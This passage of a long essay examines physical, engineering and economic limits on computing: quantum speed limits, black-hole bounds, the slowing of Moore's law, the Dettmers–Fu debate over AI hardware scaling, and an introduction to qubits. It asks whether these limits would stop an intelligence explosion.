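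The proof assumes an isolated system with fixed energy levels in a pure state, meaning one with no randomness beyond that of quantum mechanics (*Quantum Speed Limits for General Physical Processes*, 2014). *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) extends the analysis to states with additional randomness, and finds that a system can never run at the full rate if its state has some of this randomness in every direction open to the system. The rate 4E/h applies to a system that swings back and forth between two states, but a system that runs through a long series of different states can reach only half that rate, 2E/h, which is about 3 × 10³³ operations a second for each joule.

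Lloyd used the faster rate to calculate how fast one kilogram of matter could compute if all its mass were used as energy. By E = mc², a kilogram holds 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Dividing the energy among more processors does not raise the total, because each one runs proportionally slower.

In this machine, which Lloyd called the "ultimate laptop", all the matter would be turned into energy and packed into a litre, and the memory would look like a plasma at about 600 million kelvins. The laptop would also make errors, and correcting them means erasing bits, which releases at least the heat set by the Landauer limit. Lloyd estimated that it would overheat if it made more than about one error in ten billion operations. Even at that rate, it would have to take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the power output of the Sun.

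A computer made of ordinary matter would be much slower but still very fast. A kilogram contains around 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each held one bit, and the usual electrical forces between particles flipped it up to 10¹⁵ times a second, the total would be up to 10⁴⁰ operations a second. Existing quantum computers already flip single bits at the Margolus–Levitin bound, the fastest rate their energy allows, but they are slow because that energy is tiny.

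This also undermines Noosphere89's figure of 35 orders of magnitude between the limits for ordinary and quantum computers. The Margolus–Levitin bound applies to both kinds. The two limits also have different units, since one is measured in erasures per joule used and the other in operations per second per joule present in the machine. The gap between them therefore depends on the machine's power and mass. It is about 28 orders of magnitude for a one-kilogram computer drawing 300 watts, and would be smaller if the computer drew more power.

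### Memory, size and the speed of light

A system with N possible states can store log₂ N bits, so physics limits memory by limiting the number of states. Lloyd estimated the number of states available to a litre of radiation with the energy equivalent of one kilogram of mass, which gave a memory of 2 × 10³¹ bits. Multiplying the number of particle types by 10,000 would raise this figure only tenfold.

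The Bekenstein bound is more general. For anything of energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R, the information in bits is at most

I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

where c is the speed of light and ħ is h divided by 2π. The argument for it uses black holes. If someone drops an object into one, the object's entropy vanishes from view, and the hole's surface grows by an amount that depends on the object's energy and size. A black hole has entropy in proportion to its surface area. If an object could hold more than the bound allows, dropping it in would lower the total entropy of the universe, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. The argument assumes that the object's own gravity is weak and that the second law extends to black holes.

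For one kilogram in a ball ten centimetres across, the Bekenstein bound is about 10⁴² bits, eleven orders of magnitude more than Lloyd's estimate. The bound is correct but very loose here, and only a black hole reaches it. A black hole of that width would hold about 4 × 10⁶⁷ bits, the most that any object of that width could hold, and would have more than five times the mass of the Earth.

The speed of light limits how quickly the parts of a computer can communicate. A signal takes at least 2R/c to cross a machine of radius R. In the ultimate laptop that is a third of a nanosecond, during which each bit could flip about ten billion times. Each part must therefore do most of its work without the latest results from distant parts. This suits problems that split into independent pieces but is little use for a long chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before.

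On a larger scale, the delay starts to affect the generation time. A signal takes at least 42 milliseconds to cross an Earth-sized computer. If a calculation had a billion steps and each needed a result from the far side, it would take 16 months, however many operations the computer could do in the meantime. A clever designer would avoid such calculations or run them in a small part of the machine, but then the rest of it would contribute little.

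Getting information in and out is a related problem. Markov points out that the number of connections to a solid block of chips grows with its surface area, while the number of components grows with its volume. Lloyd gives the example of a computer with 10²³ bits, one for each atom in a few grams of matter. Reading them out one at a time at a trillion bits a second would take thousands of years.

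### When a computer becomes a black hole

Packing a computer more tightly shortens the delays, but only up to a point. A mass M collapses into a black hole if it fits inside the Schwarzschild radius,

R = 2GM / c²

where G is Newton's gravitational constant. For one kilogram this is about 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres, far smaller than a proton. Lloyd calculated that such a black hole could still do 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, on about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, and that a signal could travel round it in about the time one bit takes to flip. It would evaporate within about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Nobody knows whether a black hole can be programmed or whether its answer could be read, and Lloyd left that to a future theory of quantum gravity.

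Adding more computers would also eventually produce a black hole. If their density stays constant, their total mass grows as the cube of the pile's radius. The Schwarzschild radius is proportional to mass, so it eventually exceeds the radius of the pile. In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, Roberts concluded that about 10³⁷ of the graphics processing units (GPUs) that run AI would collapse. He based this on an Nvidia server that holds eight H100s, weighs 130 kilograms and fills 0.15 cubic metres. With those measurements, the collapse comes at about 2 × 10³⁶ servers, or 2 × 10³⁷ GPUs. They would have the mass of 150 million Suns, and a ball of them centred on the Sun would reach into the asteroid belt.

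A pile of real servers would collapse much earlier. Cold matter with more than two or three times the mass of the Sun cannot support itself against its own gravity, and the pile would pass that mass with fewer than 10²⁹ servers. But gravity limits only how many computers can sit close together. Spreading them over a larger volume avoids the collapse but lengthens the delays between them.

Roberts also discussed nearer limits. At the time, the supercomputers that could train the best models cost about $100 million. If each generation cost ten times as much as the last, private companies could pay for two or three more, and the entire world economy for about five. A million of the Nvidia servers would need as much electricity as New York City at its summer peak. These limits are some thirty orders of magnitude below the black-hole limit, and Roberts did not claim that anyone would get near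 10³⁷ GPUs.

Roberts used the example to criticize how some people imagine an AI with unlimited computation and then accept any danger that is logically possible. No machine can have unlimited computation, so Roberts argued that this method is too broad and that self-improvement must stop somewhere. Roberts thought this matters to someone who sees AI as an infinitely powerful god, but probably not to someone who sees it as a technology, even an extremely transformative one.

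### The energy within reach

A civilisation could try to escape the limits on a single machine by spreading through space and computing indefinitely. Krauss and Starkman calculated the most it could ever compute. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, sufficiently distant galaxies recede too fast for light ever to close the gap, so the civilisation can never reach anything beyond that horizon.

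In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman (2004) imagined a civilisation that sends out a shell of self-replicating machines at nearly the speed of light. The machines turn the matter they meet into radiation and beam the energy home. The beam can return from only an eighth of the volume inside the cosmic horizon, and the expansion of the universe reduces the energy that arrives to an eighth on average. The civilisation collects about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules. Nothing can cool below the temperature of the horizon, about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins, without constantly using energy. Dividing the collected energy by kT ln 2, with T set to that temperature, gives a limit of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits processed over the whole of the future.

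That is close to Lloyd's estimate, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, that the universe could have performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang. It also limits how long Moore's law can continue. Krauss and Starkman concluded that no civilisation could keep up the historical pace of doubling for more than 600 years.

The calculation assumes that the energy driving the expansion stays constant and that processing a bit uses the Landauer minimum energy. A reversible computer would not have to use that much energy for each operation. The earlier *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (Krauss and Starkman, 1999) argues that this would not make computation endless, because a finite supply of information allows only a finite number of different computations, and a system with finite memory must eventually erase something to make room.

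### Whether such loose bounds matter

The LessWrong reader who objected that physical bounds are too loose to matter was apparently the essayist Gwern Branwen, whom another participant mentions by name. Branwen multiplied Lloyd's figure for one kilogram by the mass of the Earth, 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms. The product is about 3 × 10⁷⁵ operations a second. The largest supercomputer of the time did 1.1 exaflops, or 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second, so the gap was 57 orders of magnitude, or some 190 doublings. (A FLOP takes hundreds of elementary operations or more, which lowers this by up to ten doublings.)

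Branwen deliberately wrote the product as 3 × 10⁶⁵, which is wrong by ten orders of magnitude, then admitted the error in a footnote and asked whether the reader had noticed. If a factor of ten billion makes no difference to the conclusion, the conclusion did not depend on the bound. Branwen also asked what an AI could do with another thirty orders of magnitude of computing power that it could not do with another twenty, and how anyone would know. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on Branwen's website, makes a similar case against arguments from computational complexity.

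Roberts had asked almost the same question, whether any godlike power would be out of reach with 10³⁶ GPUs but possible with 10³⁷. Answering questions and doing science clearly did not qualify, since people do both without GPUs. Roberts was unsure about creating artificial life and simulating a billion copies of a person, and suggested that someone work out the physics.

If a brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, simulating a billion brains would take roughly 10²⁴ FLOP a second. That is about thirty times what all the world's AI chips can do today, based on the rated speed of an H100. At the Landauer limit it would take only 33 kilowatts, about what three of Roberts's servers use. Copying a particular person exactly might take many orders of magnitude more computation than running a mind of the same ability, and nobody knows how to do either. But even if a billion exact copies took a trillion times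 as much computation, they would need 3 × 10¹⁶ watts at the Landauer limit, which is less than a fifth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth and still far from the black hole limit.

Noosphere89 replied to Branwen that the post was about ordinary irreversible computers, for which the Landauer limit is much tighter. The reply is fair, since no such computer could approach the figure of 3 × 10⁷⁵, but the tighter limit is still very high. Forethought estimates that AI's share of electricity could rise a hundredfold, and that solar power on Earth could raise the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Combined with a three-million-fold gain in efficiency, these increases would multiply today's AI compute by almost a trillion, to about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP a second, the equivalent of nearly four billion brains for each person now alive.

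The part of Noosphere89's argument that still holds is about time. Only 22 of those doublings come from better chips. The other 18 or so require new power stations and factories, which take time to build.

The table shows how many doublings each ceiling would leave and how long they would last at two speeds. One doubling a month is the fastest pace allowed in the version of Solomonoff's example that stays finite, and one every two years is the traditional pace of Moore's law. The Landauer rows start from today's AI chips, Roberts's from the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and the last two from a one-exaflop machine.

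| Ceiling | Doublings left | At one a month | At one every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit, present power supply | 22 | 1.8 years | 44 years |
| Landauer limit, Forethought's Earth-based power | 40 | 3.3 years | 80 years |
| Roberts's ball of GPUs | 100 | 8.3 years | 200 years |
| Earth's mass as ordinary matter | 155 | 13 years | 310 years |
| Earth's mass at Lloyd's limit | 190 | 16 years | 380 years |

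Exponential growth reaches even very distant limits quickly. If computing capacity doubled every month, it would reach the limit set by the mass of the Earth in 16 years. Disputes over the exact limit change the timing very little. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity limits the accuracy of any clock, and that Lloyd's figure is therefore too high by a factor of a thousand for parallel calculations and a billion for serial ones. That would remove 10 or 30 doublings out of 190. Roberts is therefore right that the growth has to stop, and fairly soon if it is fast, but Branwen is also right that it could go a very long way first. Most people would count 22 doublings in under two years as an explosion.

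Blind search is the one kind of task that even the loosest bounds restrict. Suppose a problem has 400 on-off switches and the only way to solve it is to try every setting. There are 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ settings, nearly twice the number of bits that Krauss and Starkman allow a civilisation for the rest of time. Each added switch doubles the work, so Branwen's Earth-mass computer, though 57 orders of magnitude faster than an exaflop machine, could handle only about 190 more switches in the same time.

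## Whether each new limit has slowed progress in chips

Engineers were running into limits on computers long before there were chips, so two premises of the sceptical argument can be tested against history. The second premise is that today's chips have a ceiling too low for a singularity, and the fourth is that every computing paradigm meets a new limit that takes time to pass. Most of the history concerns Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he forecast a doubling every two years instead, and the industry adopted that rate as a target.

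### Kurzweil's five paradigms

Kurzweil saw Moore's law as the latest part of a longer trend. He plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, starting with the machines that tabulated the 1890 American census, and divided the record into five paradigms: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. Moore's law describes only the fifth. By his estimate, the time this number took to double fell from about three years in the early twentieth century to about one year by the century's end, with no obvious break between paradigms.

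On this account, each paradigm follows an S-curve. A new kind of switch is expensive and unreliable at first, then improves rapidly, then improves more slowly as it nears its limit. By then its successor is already in development and takes over. The upper edge of these overlapping curves can look exponential even though each one levels off.

For that to happen, the ceilings must keep rising by a similar factor at similar intervals. If each paradigm ends up a thousand times better than the last and a new one takes over every twenty years, growth averages 41% a year. If one successor arrives ten years late, growth over those thirty years drops to 26% a year, then returns to its old pace. A single delay of this kind postpones later progress by ten years but does not slow it permanently. For a permanent slowdown, the delays would have to get longer or the gains smaller with each new paradigm,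 and the fourth premise does not establish either.

But Kurzweil chose the series after it was clear which technologies had won. IBM spent years on computers made from superconducting switches and gave up in 1983. Cray Computer Corporation, founded by the supercomputer designer Seymour Cray, went bankrupt in 1995 after building a machine from gallium arsenide instead of silicon. Neither project counts as a paradigm on the chart, and a chart that includes only successful technologies will always show one success after another. The boundaries between paradigms are also debatable. Integrated circuits consist of transistors, so counting by type of switch gives one paradigm fewer. Either way, there are only three or four transitions, which is not many to extrapolate from.

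No law guarantees that a new technology will take over when an old one reaches its limit. Solomonoff acknowledged this when he called the expectation of further technologies a faith. Airliners went from propellers to jets in the 1950s and have flown at about the same speed ever since. Concorde flew twice as fast, so physics did not set that limit, but the plane never made commercial sense. Kurzweil expected flat silicon chips, his fifth paradigm, to reach their limit around 2020 and three-dimensional molecular circuits, his sixth, to replace them. AI companies still buy silicon chips, which have lasted longer than he predicted, and molecular circuits have not replaced them.

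### Why clock speeds stopped rising

Until about 2005, making transistors smaller also made them faster and less power-hungry. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had explained why in 1974, and the rule now bears his name. The power that a transistor uses in switching is roughly

P = CV²f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is how often it switches. Now shrink every dimension by a factor of 1.4 and lower the voltage by the same factor. C falls by 1.4, V² falls by 2, and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as fast, so P halves. Twice as many transistors fit into the same area, which means the chip as a whole gives off no more heat than before. Under Dennard scaling each generation could therefore do about 2.8 times as much work on the same power.

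This stopped because the voltage could not keep falling. A transistor never turns off completely. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) note in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that even an ideal one needs a voltage drop of about 0.06 volts to reduce the current tenfold. (CMOS is the standard way of building silicon chips.) Lowering the switching threshold by 0.12 volts would let a hundred times as much current leak through every idle transistor. With the voltage stuck, P no longer halves, and a chip with twice as many transistors, each running faster, gives off twice the heat.

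According to Markov, Intel abruptly cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor in 2004 because it would have needed awkward cooling. Industry forecasters had expected 10 gigahertz from a generation of chips that ran at 3 to 4. The H100 runs at 1.83 gigahertz, slower than a good desktop computer of 2004.

Chipmakers responded by putting several processors, or cores, on each chip. Two cores running at half speed can do the same work as one at full speed, and a slower core needs less voltage. If the voltage drops by a fifth, the pair uses only 64% as much power. The catch is that the work has to divide. If a fraction p of a task can run in parallel on N cores, Amdahl's law gives the speed-up as

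1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

A task that is 95% parallel can never run more than 20 times faster than on one core, however many cores it has. Ordinary programs often speed up less than that. Neural networks speed up much more, because most of their work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and the individual multiplications can be done at the same time. GPUs, which have thousands of small cores, suited them well.

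Some forecasts were too pessimistic. Markov reported in 2014 that overheating would soon force designers to leave 99% of a chip switched off at any moment. The share stayed well below that, partly because designers used the space for specialised circuits and partly because customers accepted hotter chips, such as the H100, which can draw 700 watts.

Even so, progress slowed. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computation available per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. Over twenty years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by about 10,000 and the second by about 170. The faster period included two changes of paradigm, from vacuum tubes to separate transistors and then to integrated circuits, which did not lower the average much. The slowdown came in the middle of a paradigm, when no successor was ready.

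### The cost of moving data

Shrinking a transistor reduces the energy needed to switch it, but charging a centimetre of wire still takes about as much energy as before. Ho and colleagues found that the capacitance of on-chip wires stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre from 2007 to 2022. Arithmetic has therefore come to use little energy compared with fetching the numbers it needs. By their figures, one operation on 16-bit numbers uses about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). Sending a 16-bit number across the chip uses about 64 times as much energy, and reading it from a separate memory chip uses about 530 times as much.

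Delays also grew. Markov writes that switching was the main cause of delay until 2000, when wires overtook it. By 2014 a signal could no longer cross a chip in one clock cycle, and 50–80% of the gates in fast chips were repeaters, which do no calculation.

Designers have no straightforward replacement for the wire, so they have found ways to use it less. They put small, fast memories next to the processors, use each number in many multiplications once it arrives, and stack memory chips beside the processor, where thousands of short connections can run in parallel. This stacked memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), is now standard in AI chips. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes a second and that of its successor, the B200, as 8 terabytes a second.

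Chip designers have also shortened the numbers from 32 bits to 16, 8 and now 4, which works because neural networks tolerate rounding well. Shorter numbers need less memory traffic and much less circuitry, because the size of a simple multiplier grows with roughly the square of the number of bits. The H100 can do about 590 operations in the time it takes to load one 8-bit number, and the B200 can do about 560 in the time it takes to load one 4-bit number. By this measure, memory has kept up with arithmetic between the two generations, but only because the numbers are half as long. This cannot go on for long, because two more halvings would bring the numbers down to a single bit.

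Over a longer period, memory bandwidth has fallen far behind arithmetic. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, a page from the venture capital firm Wing VC, estimates that peak arithmetic grew about 60,000-fold over two decades while memory bandwidth grew 100-fold, or roughly 73% a year against 26%. Any task that spends its time waiting for data is limited by the slower rate.

Stacking the processors themselves would shorten the wires, but the gain is limited. Markov describes a 1988 result that a calculation taking t steps on a flat grid of processors needs at least about t^(3/4) steps on a three-dimensional grid. Leaving constants aside, a million steps could shrink to about 32,000. That would need an unlimited number of layers, and Markov found that chips with two or three layers offered more modest benefits. Heat from each layer also has to escape through the others.

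### Smaller transistors and shorter light

Factories print chips with light, which blurs fine detail. Even with the best lenses, the smallest spot is about as wide as the light's wavelength divided by 2.8. For the 193-nanometre lasers that manufacturers used for many years, that is 69 nanometres, which should have stopped them at around the 65-nanometre generation. Markov describes how they reached the 14-nanometre generation with the same lasers. Engineers calculated how the light would blur and distorted the stencil to compensate. They also printed single layers in several exposures.

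The long-term solution was extreme ultraviolet light, which has a much shorter wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Manufacturers began using it for mass production in 2019, more than thirty years after the first experiments. The limit took decades to pass, but for most of that time progress did not have to wait, because engineers kept getting more out of the old lasers. The time needed to develop a successor slows progress only if the existing technology reaches its limits first.

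Leaking current nearly ended progress in transistors. A thin insulating layer separates the part of a transistor that controls the current from the part that carries it. Markov gives the layer's thickness in the 22-nanometre generation as half a nanometre, or a few atoms, which is thin enough for current to leak through. Ho and colleagues report that leakage rose from about 0.01% of switching power in chips with one-micrometre features to about 10% at 100 nanometres, and forecasters in the early 2000s expected it to dominate power use by the end of the decade. It did not, because manufacturers stood the current-carrying channel up as a fin and wrapped the control around it. This design, called the FinFET, cut leakage per transistor by orders of magnitude. A 2014 study put leakage below 2% of a processor's energy use.

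So the forecasters overestimated future clock speeds and underestimated progress in transistors. Their record gives little reason to trust either a confident date for the end of Moore's law or a confident claim that it will continue. In 2014 the industry consensus was that Moore's law would last another ten to twenty years.

The sizes in the names of chip generations no longer match any measurement on the chip. In the "3-nanometre" generation, neighbouring transistor gates are about 48 nanometres apart, and in the industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues use, this falls to 38 nanometres by 2037. That is a reduction of about a fifth in fifteen years, whereas under Moore's law every length used to shrink by nearly a third every two years. Manufacturers now join pieces of silicon together instead. The B200 has 208 billion transistors to the H100's 80 billion, but it consists of two joined pieces,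 each about the size of an H100 and holding only 30% more transistors. Joining pieces makes the product faster, but it doesn't make each transistor cheaper the way shrinking did.

### The growing research effort behind Moore's law

Moore's law became much harder to maintain, even though chips kept improving at a steady rate. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They estimated the effective number of researchers by adding up the research spending of Intel, Samsung and more than two dozen other firms and dividing it by the wage of a highly educated worker. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of transistor counts divided by that number. The growth rate held steady from 1971 to 2014 while the number of researchers rose 18-fold,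 so productivity fell by a factor of 18. On their most conservative count of the spending, it fell by a factor of 8.

Clancy argues in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* that researchers' shift from density to other goals, such as saving power, is not enough to explain the decline in research productivity. For productivity to have stayed constant, the share of semiconductor research aimed at density would have had to fall from 100% in 1970 to about 5% in 2015. If anything, the end of Dennard scaling makes the decline look worse, because doubling density no longer brought faster clocks after 2005.

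This is good evidence for part of the fourth premise. Without the extra researchers, progress would have slowed a great deal. If the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, the equation that Ord takes from Jones, with no allowance for duplicated work, gives roughly ten doublings over the 43 years instead of twenty-one.

Yet the same figures can support the opposite conclusion about self-improvement. Research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors doubled twenty-one times, or about five times for each doubling of effort. In Jones's terms, λ (the return to adding researchers) is about five times β (the rate at which ideas get harder to find), far above the threshold for explosive growth. If AI systems did all the research on chips, and twice as many transistors meant twice as many artificial researchers, improvement would accelerate even if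 ideas kept getting harder to find at the historical rate.

The model leaves out manufacturing time. A new chip design takes months to manufacture, a new plant takes years to build, and extreme ultraviolet lithography took decades to develop. Cleverer researchers might shorten these times, but nobody knows by how much. The time needed to produce each generation of chips is therefore a more likely obstacle to an explosion in hardware than a shortage of ideas.

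### How much room silicon has left

Ho and colleagues set out to estimate how efficient silicon chips could become without a change of paradigm. They counted two costs for each operation: the energy to switch the transistors, and the energy to charge the wires between them. In their notation,

E = Q·N_T + C_L·L·N·V²

Q is the heat from switching one transistor, and N_T is the number of transistors that an operation switches. C_L is the capacitance of a given length of wire, L is the average length of a wire, N is the number of wires and V is the voltage. They gave each quantity a range, such as 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules for Q. That is about ten to several hundred times the Landauer limit, because a switch that barely meets the limit would make far too many errors. They then sampled from these ranges many times and looked at the spread of results.

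The central estimate of the ceiling is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, which converts to a 207-fold improvement over the H100. The range within one standard deviation is about 40-fold to 1,000-fold. The conversion assumes that a 16-bit operation uses sixteen times as much energy as a 4-bit one, but real chips gain less than that from using shorter numbers. A B200 does 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second on about a kilowatt, or 9 × 10¹² per joule. The central estimate is about 500 times that.

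If silicon can improve only 207-fold, it has fewer than eight doublings left, compared with the 22 that Forethought counts to the Landauer limit. The 207-fold estimate leaves out reversible and analogue circuits, memory that also performs calculations, and optical connections. Any of these might allow a larger improvement, but engineers would have to redesign the chip to use them.

The second premise, that this ceiling is too low, is clearly false for some kinds of singularity. Suppose chips at the 207-fold ceiling replaced today's 17.1 million H100-equivalents and used no more electricity. At Forethought's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for a brain, they would match about seven billion brains, nearly one for each person alive. With the 300,000-fold increase in electricity that Forethought thinks possible on Earth, ordinary silicon would match about 250,000 brains per person. The figure for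 the brain could be wrong by orders of magnitude, and many brains are not equivalent to one very good one. But a sceptic who accepts these estimates can't claim that an intelligence explosion needs a new paradigm to have enough compute. A godlike singularity might need one if it requires vastly more compute than these estimates allow.

If energy efficiency keeps improving at the rate reported in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024), silicon chips would reach the central estimate of the ceiling around 2038, about 16 years after the H100's release in 2022. The one-standard-deviation range is about 2033 to 2043.

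Energy efficiency also limits how cheap computing can become. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and that the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If chips became free and reached the 207-fold ceiling on energy efficiency, while the price of electricity stayed the same, a calculation would cost about 2,300 times less than in 2023. At the present rate of decline, prices would fall that far in about twenty years.

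Epoch AI measured that rate, 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), from the chips sold in each quarter of 2023 to 2025. Improvement was uneven. The measure rose only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, which could have been mistaken for a halt, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

The table compares growth in single chips with growth in the total.

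| What grew | Period | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per joule | 1946–2000 | 59% | 1.5 years |
| Computation per joule | after 2000 | 29% | 2.7 years |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 41% | 2 years |
| Computation per joule, leading AI chips | up to 2024 | 40% | 2 years |
| Performance per dollar, AI chips | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | since 2024 | 150% | 9 months |
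| Compute for frontier training runs | since 2020 | 400% | 5 months |

Chips for AI have improved faster than chips in general since 2000, though not as fast as computers did before then. Rahman finds in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that AI chips' speed at 16-bit arithmetic grew by 36% a year, and that shorter number formats and specialised circuits added to this. The last two rows of the table are much higher than the rest because they also include spending.

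### Whether scaling had only one or two years left

In December 2025 the computer scientist Tim Dettmers published *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, which argues bluntly that a ceiling is near. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means an AI that can do everything a human can, including physical work.) Dettmers knows the hardware well, having developed widely used methods for running AI models on numbers stored in fewer bits. The essay starts with the difficulty of moving data. Chips already do arithmetic easily, so adding more arithmetic capacity is useless unless memory can keep it supplied with data, and memory is much harder to improve.

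Dettmers argued that GPUs reached their best performance per dollar around 2018, and that the improvements since then came from features that designers can add only once: 16-bit arithmetic, circuits for multiplying matrices, stacked memory, and then 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. He expected the remaining gains, from better ways of connecting the chips in a rack, to run out in 2026 or 2027.

Dettmers also argued from a general principle that linear progress needs exponential growth in resources. For years GPUs improved exponentially, so developers could make steady progress with fairly steady spending. Once GPUs stop improving, spending has to grow exponentially to sustain that progress. He estimated that this left "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling". He applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. A superintelligence could fill gaps in what AI can do, but it would face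 the same rising costs and could do little to improve chips that were already close to their limits.

Dan Fu, a researcher at Together AI, replied within days. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that developers are wasting most of their hardware's capacity. Leading training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could do, and running a finished model often uses less than 10%. Fu also pointed out that the models people were judging had been trained on older chips, and that clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips had hardly begun to produce results.

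By Fu's figures, raising chip utilization in training from 20% to a perfect 100% would multiply useful compute by only five, which is how much training compute for frontier models grows in a single year. Going from 5% to 50% when running models would multiply it by ten, but both gains can happen only once.

Dettmers and Fu were also partly describing the same thing. A chip that produces text for one user has to load the whole model from memory for every word or fragment of a word. According to Wing VC, it then does one or two operations for each byte it loads, though it was designed for two or three hundred, so most of its arithmetic capacity sits idle until more data arrives. In their debate on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers presented the movement of data as a physical constraint and Fu presented the idle capacity as an opportunity. Serving many users at once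 reduces the waste, because the chip can use each pass through the model's weights for all of them. How much of the remaining waste can be recovered by software is an engineering question, and a year of results gives some idea of the answer.

The claim about 2018 does not hold up. Epoch AI's measure of performance multiplies the number of operations by the length of the numbers, so halving a chip's precision to double its speed does not raise its score. On that measure, Nvidia's GB300, on sale since 2025, gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 of 2016, a gain of 49% a year. It gives about 3.6 times as much as the A100 of 2020, or 29% a year. The slower growth gives Dettmers some support, but it is not a plateau. Nvidia's profit margins also hide part of the improvement. Google's TPU v6e, priced at what Google pays to have it made, gives two and a half times as much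 performance per dollar as the GB300.

Many of the gains came from features that a designer can add only once, but so did most earlier progress in chips. Faster clocks, multiple cores and fins each helped for a while and then stopped helping. Dettmers's argument also requires that nothing is left to add. This is nearly right for shorter numbers, but it looks premature for memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from an index that accounts for memory and connections between chips. These matter more than they used to because long tasks by AI agents now dominate the use of deployed models, as Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) observe. Epoch AI also estimates that the total memory bandwidth shipped with AI chips has been growing at least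 fourfold a year, though much of that growth comes from selling more chips.

The forecast about scaling has up to another year to run. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reported that training compute was still growing fivefold a year and that its index of what the best models can do was still rising by 14 points a year. The index had risen by only 6 points a year for the kind of model that came before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Dettmers's principle predicts that the index will rise linearly while compute grows exponentially. But it doesn't predict how fast the index will rise, and the change to reasoning models more than doubled that rate.

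Dettmers's argument about money is stronger. The cost of training a frontier model has been rising 3.5-fold a year. If a frontier run costs $1 billion today and that trend continues, one will cost more than $500 billion in five years, and no foreseeable improvement in chips would prevent that. Growth already shows signs of slowing. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. Meta's Hyperion site should have two and a half times the capacity of Colossus 2 by January 2028, which is well short of fivefold growth a year. A data centre of that class takes about two years to build, so companies have already committed to much of what will open by the end of 2027, when Dettmers's longer deadline expires.

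After that date, the supply of chips also sets a limit. Training compute is growing twice as fast as chip sales, so the largest run's share of the world's computing power doubles every year. All of today's AI chips, working together for six months at 20% utilisation, could complete a run about 200 times the size of Grok 4's. If both trends continued, within about eight years a single training run would need every AI chip in the world, well before silicon reaches the 207-fold ceiling.

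## What quantum computers could and could not speed up

If money or chips run short before silicon reaches its limits, a different kind of computer might keep progress going. The third premise of the sceptical argument is that only a new computing paradigm could supply enough compute for a singularity. The best-known candidate is the quantum computer, which would be enormously faster than any ordinary machine at a few tasks but enormously slower at the arithmetic that AI chips mainly do.

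### Qubits, interference and measurement

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of the two, which physicists write as

α|0⟩ + β|1⟩

The numbers α and β are amplitudes. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and ends the combination. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so two routes to the same result can cancel, which physicists call interference.

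The Hadamard gate, a common quantum operation, shows how amplitudes can cancel. It turns |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. If a qubit starts at 0, measuring it after one use of the gate gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, like a fair coin toss. A second coin toss would be just as random, but using the gate twice before measuring returns the qubit to 0 every time, because the two routes to 1 have amplitudes of ½ and −½, which add up to zero.

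A group of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for each string of n bits, and a single gate can change all of them. Forty qubits have about 1.1 trillion amplitudes. A quantum computer can run a calculation on a combination of all possible inputs, which is why it is popularly said to try every answer at once. But a measurement gives only one random input and its answer, and an ordinary computer can do the same by picking an input at random. Nor can anyone use forty qubits to store a trillion numbers. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) notes that n qubits can store only n ordinary bits, a limit set by a theorem known as Holevo's bound.

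A quantum algorithm helps only if, before measurement, the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers build up. Researchers know how to arrange this for some problems, and the speedup depends on how much structure the problem has.

### Factoring and simulation

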